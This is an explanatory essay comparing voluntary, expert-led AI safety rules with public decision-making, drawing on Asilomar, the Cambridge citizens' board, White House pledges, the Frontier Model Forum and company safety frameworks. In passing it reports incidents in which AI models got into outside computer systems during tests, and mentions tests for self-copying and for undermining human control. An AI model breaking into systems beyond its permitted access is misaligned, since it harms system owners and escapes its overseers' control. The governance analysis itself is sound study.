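# Frontier AI companies' preference for voluntary, expert-led safety rules over public decisions

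## Self-regulation by experts and decision by the public

The term "frontier AI" refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and to the few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models write text and computer code and can carry out long tasks on their own. Some of these abilities could also help a person break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, so somebody has to decide how to test new models for such dangers and what to do if the tests find any. Since 2023 the companies have mostly decided this themselves. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated documents in 2025 on managing these risks. It found that most such efforts were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of the practices legal requirements.

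The dispute over this arrangement is mainly about whether the people who understand the technology or the people who bear the risks should decide which risks AI developers may take. Experts can tell a likely danger from an imaginary one, and they can change a rule quickly when they learn something new. But they also want to develop the technology, and the people who would suffer from an accident never agreed to the risk.

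A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make and no authority can penalise it for breaking. Self-governance is broader and covers any case in which companies or experts set, apply and change the rules for their own work. In public decision-making, legislatures, regulators, courts, voters or citizens' panels make rules that bind companies.

Molecular biologists had much the same dispute in the 1970s. People still invoke how the biologists handled it whenever a new technology causes alarm (Cobb, 2025, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*).

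### The scientists at Asilomar

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, traces the controversy over it to a telephone call in 1971. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at another laboratory, called to object, and Berg postponed that part of the experiment.

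Within two years the joining technique had become far easier, and researchers at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. Berg led the resulting committee. In July 1974 its members asked scientists worldwide to voluntarily defer two kinds of experiment: those that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and those that joined DNA from animal viruses to other DNA able to copy itself. Berg and Singer, who both helped to organise what came next, write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that every laboratory observed the pause.

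The Asilomar conference was a four-day, invitation-only meeting in California in February 1975, and Berg drew up the final list of participants. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, counted 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. Apart from the journalists, nearly all were molecular biologists, with a handful of lawyers. The journalists had to promise not to file stories until the conference ended. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate recombinant DNA research on their own and that the public had to take part. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

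In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) proposed four levels of containment, matched to estimated risk. At the lowest level, workers wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at the bench. Low-risk work added safety cabinets and a ban on pipetting by mouth. Moderate-risk work required gloves, filtered vacuum lines and air pressure below that of the surrounding rooms. High-risk work required air locks, showers on leaving and treatment of the exhaust air. The scientists also proposed biological barriers, in the form of weakened bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory. They then assigned types of experiment to these levels. Putting random fragments of mammal DNA into bacteria, for instance, called for moderate containment and a weakened host, because the DNA might contain hidden viruses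 able to infect people. Experiments with DNA from a cold-blooded animal could usually be done in a low-risk laboratory. The scientists judged that no existing containment was good enough for a few experiments, including any with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, and that nobody should do them yet.

Berg and colleagues acknowledged that the assignments were guesses, called them interim, and expected to raise or lower them as evidence came in. Anthropic loosely modeled the AI Safety Levels it adopted in 2023 on graded laboratory safety of this kind.

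Agreement on all this did not come easily. On the last evening, a panel of lawyers talked about negligence suits and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with the final say over the scientists' experiments. By Fredrickson's account, this prospect of outside control made the scientists more determined to unite and agree on their own rules. The next morning they voted by show of hands on a text that the organisers had written overnight. Only four or five people opposed it, among them James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Some of the resistance to politicians was older. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* recounts that Lederberg testified in 1968 against a proposed national commission on the social questions raised by the new biology.

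The agenda left out two large subjects. One was the ethics of altering plants, animals and people. Berg and Singer say that the organisers omitted it deliberately, partly for lack of time and partly because such uses seemed speculative and distant. The other was biological weapons. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the opening session that the technique was possibly the most potent available for biological warfare and that the meeting was not designed to deal with that question. A working group wanted the final statement to call for a ban by treaty, but the organisers did not include this. Cobb notes that the Soviet Union had by then begun a weapons programme using recombinant DNA. A stronger statement from California probably would not have stopped it. Still, the organisers had limited the discussion to the danger they knew how to contain, and nobody outside their circle could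 add the other subjects to the agenda.

The day after the conference, a new advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Fredrickson, who was by then the NIH's director, issued full guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. At EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The NIH could withhold money from scientists who ignored the rules. However, the original guidelines bound only research that the NIH supported, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), and other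 federal agencies agreed only later to require the same of the researchers they funded.

Berg and Singer count the outcome as a success because the rules started strict and loosened as knowledge grew, Congress passed no restrictive law, and millions of experiments caused no documented harm to public health. They are not neutral judges, and neither is Fredrickson, but he weakens his own side's case by cautioning that the later absence of accidents should not count as evidence in judging the conference. Nobody in 1975 knew how the risks would turn out, and a reckless decision could have ended just as well.

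### The citizens of Cambridge

On 23 June 1976, the same day the NIH released its guidelines, residents packed the city hall in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for a hearing on a laboratory that Harvard wanted for this research. About two weeks later, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. The council later extended the moratorium by three months. It also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise it.

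James Sullivan, the city manager, chose the members and explained his choice in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). Some people had urged him to appoint supporters and opponents of the research, with a few neutral citizens between them. Sullivan thought the two camps would fight over the neutral members. Others wanted a panel of biologists and geneticists. He rejected that too, because the quarrel had started among scientists and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without a settled view. He also cited the worry that scientists with an interest in the experiments would be controlling them. So he appointed residents, including a structural engineer, a businessman who had once been mayor, a former city councillor, a nun who worked at a local hospital, and a public health nurse. (Accounts of the panel's size vary between seven and nine.) The city's health commissioner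 took the chair and one member was a doctor specialising in infectious disease, but none of the members did research of this kind.

They met twice a week for four months and heard arguments from both sides, like a jury, according to Cambridge Day. In December they decided unanimously that the research could go ahead in P3 laboratories, under the NIH guidelines and some further conditions. Each institution had to write a safety manual and train its staff. P3 experiments had to use hosts of at least the EK2 standard. Laboratories had to test their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and make a good-faith attempt to monitor whether the organisms were surviving in their workers' bodies. Each institution's safety committee had to include a technician and a member of the community with no ties to the institution.

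The panel could only recommend. The council made its conditions law on 7 February 1977, by nine votes to none. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor, had pressed for an outright ban, and when that failed he voted with the rest. Under the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), a new city committee could review proposals and visit laboratories. A violation could cost $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the facility. The council also banned any experiment that the NIH rated as needing more than P3 and EK2. The National Library of Medicine's *Engineering the Genes* calls this the first law in the country on such research. (The library's other history of the period has it that no local control ever became law, which is wrong.)

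The biologists George Wald and Matthew Meselson, who disagreed about the research itself, both told The Harvard Crimson that the panel's work had impressed them. After four months of evening meetings, the citizens arguably ended up close to where the scientists had already been, but the ordinance extended the rules beyond NIH-funded research to every recombinant DNA experiment in the city. It also gave residents a seat on the safety committees and set a penalty for violations. But the panel had advantages that would be hard to reproduce for AI. It had one type of laboratory to consider and a finished set of expert rules to start from. Sullivan had also asked it only about public health, and not about weapons, which Asilomar had avoided too.

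### Consultation by AI companies

A company can also ask the public what it thinks and keep the decision for itself. Two frontier AI companies tried this in 2023.

In May 2023, OpenAI announced its Democratic Inputs to AI programme, which offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow, within the limits of the law. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. OpenAI suggested questions for the teams to ask the public, such as how far an assistant should adapt to a user's views and when it should give medical, financial or legal advice. The winning teams tested methods such as online deliberation and structured surveys with members of the public. OpenAI had said at the outset that the results were not meant to bind its decisions, at least for the time being. In January 2024, it published what it had learned, including how often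 people's opinions shifted and how hard it was to reach people with poor internet access. It also set up a small team to work on collecting public input.

Anthropic went further and trained a model on the answers. Its model Claude already learned to judge and revise its replies against a "constitution", a list of principles that Anthropic's staff had chosen. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, published in October 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, kept those with broad support and rewrote them as principles.

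About half of the ideas in the resulting list matched Anthropic's own. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and impartiality and on making the system accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one small model on each list. The models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias across the nine categories of a standard test. But Anthropic did not replace its own constitution with the public's. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had taken one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

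These were serious experiments, and Anthropic's showed that ordinary people could write usable principles for a model. But both were about how a chatbot should behave. Neither company asked the public whether to build a more powerful model, or which dangerous abilities would justify not releasing one. Anthropic also framed the question, helped edit the answers and chose what to adopt. The Cambridge panel was also advisory, but the council it advised had already stopped the research once.

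### Binding rules and public rules

Safety rules for AI companies differ in whether anybody can punish a company for breaking them, and in whether experts or the public decide what they contain. These are separate questions, but people often talk as if the choice were between voluntary rules written by experts and binding rules made by the public.

The cases above differ in whether the rules were binding and in who made them. Scientists called the 1974 pause and nobody could enforce it, so it was both voluntary and expert-led. The NIH guidelines also came largely from experts, but a laboratory that broke them could lose its funding. Cambridge passed a binding rule through elected councillors on the advice of citizens, although much of the technical content came from the NIH. In Anthropic's exercise, members of the public supplied the principles, but the company remained free to ignore them.

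The people who write rules can change while the rules remain equally binding. In the late 1970s Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for the NIH, ordered it to add several non-scientists to the committee that oversaw the guidelines. Berg was among the scientists who protested, fearing that lay members would not understand the science, according to the National Library of Medicine. By then he had accepted binding rules, but he objected to who would write them.

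AI companies' positions on regulation need to be interpreted with the same care. A chief executive who asks for a law may want one that leaves the standards to technical specialists, or one that requires each company to follow a policy it wrote itself. Unlike a voluntary commitment, such a law could be enforced, but it would give the public little say over how much risk is acceptable. A company that opposes a particular bill may object to being bound at all, or may only distrust the people drafting it.

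### The spring of 2023

These questions became urgent for AI within a few months. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. GPT-4, a much stronger model, followed in March. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and urged governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". No leading company announced a pause, whereas the biologists of 1974 had stopped when their colleagues asked. Governments were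 under pressure to show that they were doing something. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in the country for about a month, and members of the European Parliament were adding rules for general-purpose models to a draft AI law. On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris called the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft to the White House. By July the White House had secured a set of voluntary pledges.

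## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026 and the Frontier Model Forum

Harris told the four chief executives in May 2023 that their companies had an ethical, moral and legal responsibility for the safety of their products. The administration could do little to compel them, because Congress had passed no law on the subject. White House officials spent the next eleven weeks working out a text with the companies in private. They consulted 20 foreign governments but did not hold the public comment period that an agency normally must hold before it issues a regulation, and Congress had no vote. On 21 July President Biden announced that seven companies had agreed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

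This history makes the pledges weak evidence of what the companies wanted. The government had asked for the pledges, and nobody had offered the companies a binding rule to accept or refuse. The companies also said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, so on paper the arrangement was temporary.

### The eight commitments

The companies made eight promises, some much easier for an outsider to check than others. The easiest to check is the promise to publish reports on the capabilities, limitations and suitable uses of their major new models, along with the safety tests they had run, because a reader can see whether such a report exists. The companies also promised to offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who found weaknesses in their systems, and to develop watermarks or other ways of showing that AI had produced a recording or an image.

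Red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make a model misbehave, is harder to judge. The companies promised to use both staff and outside experts, and listed the dangers to look for: help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, hacking, a model's ability to copy itself or control machinery, and harms to society such as discrimination. But they promised no minimum amount of testing and named no result that would stop a release. Such promises came only with the companies' own safety frameworks.

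The companies also said they would share information about dangers with one another and with governments. Outsiders can see that a company has joined a forum for this purpose, but not what it tells the other members. They also have difficulty checking the promise to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a company has good reason not to disclose how it guards them.

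The remaining promises were to prioritise research on AI's risks to society and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. Under the first, companies committed "generally" to things like "advancing privacy" and "protecting children". Any large technology company could probably point to something it had done under each heading.

The July text's model-specific commitments also covered only models more powerful than any then available, which, read literally, excluded GPT-4 and other models already in use. Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Few of them were likely to overtake GPT-4, and the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best existing model. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, when the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024)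 presented its signature alongside federal guidance on preventing the misuse of AI models.

### What outside assessors found

After one year, the companies' adherence was patchy, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, an ability the commitments specifically mention. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-copying. OpenAI's bounty programme excluded problems with the models themselves, and the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. But Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks the companies' safety work, conceded that the commitments were worded so vaguely that even programmes with these gaps arguably complied.

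In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed all 16 companies much more fully. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. A company earned a point if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about 76% and settled the rest with their colleagues.

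The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero. (The preprint also gives 22.9%, but its company scores average about 17%, the figure in Wang and colleagues' published abstract.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

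These scores measure disclosure. The companies had promised to publish evidence of what they did only under the commitment on public reporting, so a zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it acted without disclosing it. Companies may have good reason not to disclose how they secure model weights, but that can't fully explain the zeros, because at least one company published enough to earn the point on each security indicator. Some zeros also reflect commitments that didn't fit the company well, since several signatories mostly use models that other companies built.

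Other scores are probably too generous. The average for watermarking and related methods was 92%, but half the companies made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. The other eight averaged 84%. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even if a company's other conduct undermined the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms makes child exploitation harder to detect.

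Wang and colleagues blame much of this uncertainty on the design of the pledges. The White House created no way to monitor whether companies kept them. The researchers recommend more precise promises, suited to each type of company, and suggest that signatories publish a report within about six months on what they have done about each promise. Even a perfect score would not show that the pledges changed anything, because a company could earn points for work it would have done anyway.

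The clearest pattern in the results is the gap between the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and the other ten companies. The members took the top six places and averaged 74.4%. The paper gives an average of 40.7% for the other ten, though their listed scores average closer to 39%.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum, a non-profit industry association, on 26 July 2023, five days after the White House pledges. Its founders said it would advance safety research, identify good practice for developing and releasing frontier models, share knowledge with governments, academics and civil society, and support uses of AI against large social problems. They opened membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to making them safe, and are willing to contribute to the joint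 work. A university or a consumer group could advise the Forum but not join it. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

In October 2023 the Forum appointed a director, Chris Meserole, and set up a fund of more than $10 million with philanthropic donors to pay for independent safety research. It has since published technical reports on testing models and on writing and applying safety frameworks. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement is probably the Forum's most useful achievement, because a company that discovers a new way around its safeguards would otherwise have little reason to tell its competitors, who need to know.

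When the Forum launched, Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told the Financial Times that the companies were trying to avoid regulation by claiming they could regulate themselves, and that the rules had to come from a government representing the people. The founders argued that the companies building the most powerful models needed to agree on safety practices quickly and had the technical knowledge to do it. These claims are compatible, because the Forum can be good at working out how to test a model for dangerous abilities and still have no standing to decide how much danger the public should accept.

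The Frontier Model Forum also has no legal power over its members. It cannot fine members, inspect their laboratories or order them to delay a model. Presumably the worst it could do is expel a company, which could go on building models. By contrast, FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision, can fine brokers or bar them from the business.

The members' high scores are poor evidence that the Forum improves conduct. It admits only companies that already say a lot about safety. Six of the seven original signatories of the White House pledges are members, so the gap in scores may reflect which companies shaped the text and which signed it later. Membership also helped companies earn at least one of the 30 points, which was for belonging to a body that shares information on risks.

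### The accord of September 2026

The White House turned to pledges again after a series of incidents in which AI models got into outside computer systems during tests. On 29 September 2026 President Trump met the heads of the leading companies, and six companies signed a short document. Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here is only Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

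Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both signed in July 2023, were not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

1. The company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure that its models do not hack into other systems.
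2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to following them whether or not that happened.

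Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Nobody announced a penalty for breaking it or named an agency to enforce it. According to Duball, Trump told reporters that it was very hard for somebody to come in and examine such complex models. This is the old argument that only experts understand the work. It is hard to reconcile with the agreement, in which the companies promise to let an outside auditor conduct much the same kind of examination.

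The signatories and their allies disagreed about what they had achieved. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads as a claim that the job was done. But Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but warned that it left other questions unanswered.

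Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the harm, because the American people suffer the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsweek's commentary questioned whether anyone should rely on the morality of corporate boardrooms to govern such a dangerous technology. Pascal's point is stronger, because even decent directors may release a model too early when a competitor is about to release one.

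Congress offered no alternative that day. Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure in which a single objection stops a bill. The bill would reportedly have made safety reviews mandatory. According to Warner's office, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Because one objection was enough, the episode shows little about how many senators opposed the bill and nothing about whether the companies did. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that separate talks between the parties had already stalled. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who stood beside Trump and the executives, promised "steady hands" but no legislation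 (Roll Call, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*).

The two White House texts compare as follows.

| | July 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Staff and outside experts attack a model to find a listed set of dangers | The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment |
| Audits | Outsiders test models, but nobody audits whether the company keeps its promises | An internal team and an independent outside auditor check the controls and report to a board committee |
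| Enforcement | No penalty; the companies intend to comply until regulation replaces the pledges | No penalty; the companies acknowledge that laws may follow |

The 2026 text improves on the 2023 pledges by adding audits and by covering the period before release, when the recent break-ins happened. But the signatories had not yet written the standard that auditors would measure companies against. According to Mascellino, the auditors report to the company's own board, and he mentions no duty to publish their findings. If the findings stay with the board, outsiders will have the same trouble that Wang and colleagues had in telling whether a company had failed to act or had only failed to disclose what it did.

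In October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump cancelled that order in January 2025, but nobody withdrew the voluntary commitments of 2023, so they outlasted the binding rule that followed them. The UK has a separate text, the Dumfries House Principles.

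## Company safety frameworks and the 2024 Seoul commitments

Two months after the White House pledges of July 2023, Anthropic published a policy specifying test results that could oblige it to hold a model back. Such a policy is called a safety framework, a company's published account of how it tests models for severe risks and what it will do about them. Safety frameworks rely mainly on if-then commitments, in which a company promises that if a model shows a specified dangerous ability, specified safeguards must be in place before work continues. The level of ability that triggers this requirement is called a capability threshold.

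The idea came from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In 2023 Christiano and the centre's evaluations team, which later became the independent evaluator METR, were developing what they called responsible scaling policies. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) thanked the team for its advice.

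### Anthropic's policy of 2023

The policy covered only catastrophes, which Anthropic defined as large-scale harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter safeguards than the one below. ASL-1 was for systems that obviously posed no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed its then-current model, Claude 2, at ASL-2, the level for models that might give some information about biological weapons, but too unreliably to be of much use. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. It would also reach ASL-3 if it succeeded half the time on a set of tasks designed to reveal early signs that it could copy itself and keep running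 without human help. Anthropic did not yet define ASL-4, but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model.

Anthropic promised to test a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computing power that training would have needed without any improvement in technique. It would also test every three months to catch gains from later tuning. The tests were meant to give a warning before a model became dangerous, with a sixfold margin in effective compute between the warning level and the dangerous one. A model just below the warning level at one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still not be dangerous. This works only if somebody can measure the margin, and Anthropic conceded a year later that nobody could do so with confidence.

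If a model in training seems to become useful for making biological weapons, Anthropic's testers first check that refusal training is not hiding the extent of its ability. They then work with biosecurity experts to assess how much more dangerous a person could become with the model than with a search engine and textbooks. If the result triggers a warning, Anthropic reviews its security. Training can continue if terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be able to steal the model weights and a state could do so only at significant expense. Otherwise, Anthropic pauses training and works out whether the warning was false. If it was, Anthropic writes new tests and amends the policy before resuming. If the danger is real, training stays paused until the security is ready. If the model has already passed the danger threshold, staff lock down the weights and senior executives consider whether to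 delete them.

Anthropic must have further safeguards in place before anyone can use the model. Leading experts must spend at least dozens of hours on each subject trying, and failing, to get seriously useful weapons information from it with all its protections on. Automatic filters check for misuse, and Anthropic or its customers keep records for at least 30 days. Anthropic could still let a few vetted cancer researchers, for instance, use biological abilities that it withholds from everyone else.

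All the decisions rested with Anthropic. One of its employees, the Responsible Scaling Officer, made sure staff followed the policy and reported every quarter to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint some of its directors. The board could change the policy after consulting the trust. Anthropic also reserved the right, after consulting governments, to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it risked catastrophe.

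Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the policy's first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it deserves some credit for publishing them. But in the new version of October 2024, it lengthened the interval from three months to six and dropped the sixfold margin.

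Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, shortly before having to meet it. The standard no longer required the company to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 safeguards, which it applied because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. Anthropic justified the change by saying that large numbers of people were more likely to get hold of an unguarded model by defeating its filters than through a theft. That may well be right, but the company both set the standard and judged whether it had met it.

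### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

OpenAI's April 2025 version tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is "High" in one of them if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must then have safeguards ready before release. It is "Critical" if it could create new routes to severe harm. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development, and it promises to halt further work until it has specified adequate ones. A staff group called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee can reverse the decision. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so some of these terms may have changed.

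Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its framework has levels for misuse, including biological weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation, and for models that could greatly speed up AI research. It also takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. DeepMind runs early-warning tests, and once a model reaches a level, staff must write a safety case before general release. This is a structured argument that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and governance bodies inside Google decide whether it is good enough. This process leaves more to the reviewers' judgement than OpenAI's framework does.

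OpenAI and DeepMind can amend their frameworks themselves, and by the spring of 2025 both had left room to do less if competitors did less. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the change publicly and satisfy itself that it was not adding meaningfully to the overall danger. In February 2025 DeepMind described some of its safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic had added a comparable clause in October 2024.

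### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments hosted a summit on AI in Seoul, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included the leading American developers, Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. Magic, MiniMax, 01.AI and Nvidia joined later.

The signatories promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds. If they could not, they would not develop or deploy the model. They also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025. These promises were more demanding than those the White House had obtained, and an outsider can easily check whether a company met the deadline. But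 each company chose its own thresholds, with input from governments only "as appropriate", and nobody could penalise a company that set them too high or published nothing.

By late 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives the same total. A government would have needed a law to force the other eight to publish.

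Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the 12 frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025). They used 65 weighted criteria based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage danger. The criteria cover four dimensions: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses and evaluates them, what it does to reduce them, and who inside the company is responsible. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the 12 on every criterion would have scored 52%.

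Almost none of the companies put a number on the risk they would accept, or said clearly which abilities would make them stop development. The researchers also found much of the wording so vague that an outsider would have trouble judging whether a company had complied. Wang and colleagues had the same problem with the White House pledges, but the companies could blame that wording on negotiations with the government, whereas they wrote these frameworks themselves.

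Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that AI risk management is a young field and that companies cannot yet be expected to match industries with decades of accident records. This is a fair defence of a company that can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but a weaker one for a company that doesn't say who can stop a release, since that takes no new science. The grades are based on companies' written frameworks, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework requires.

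### The end of Anthropic's promise to pause

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced it with version 3.0, a complete rewrite that no longer included this commitment.

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic gave a collective-action problem as its reason. The danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one pauses to build safeguards and the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace. The company that paused falls behind and can no longer do useful safety research or influence the others. A pause by one careful company could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought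 it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument holds only if Anthropic does more good by staying at the frontier than harm by speeding up the race, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that. Any company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them pauses. The usual remedy is a rule that binds every company, and Anthropic itself wrote that the best solution was probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. Its Seoul commitment contained no exception for what competitors might do.

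Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards and divided the rest of the policy into its own plans and its recommendations for the industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the weights became one of the recommendations. The new policy relies mainly on disclosure:

- Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models, including some that only its staff use, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. The board and the trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead rests heavily on competitors' models being dangerous too.
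- A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments.
- Anthropic will still delay a model in two situations. One is when it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. The other is when all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards and its own are weaker.

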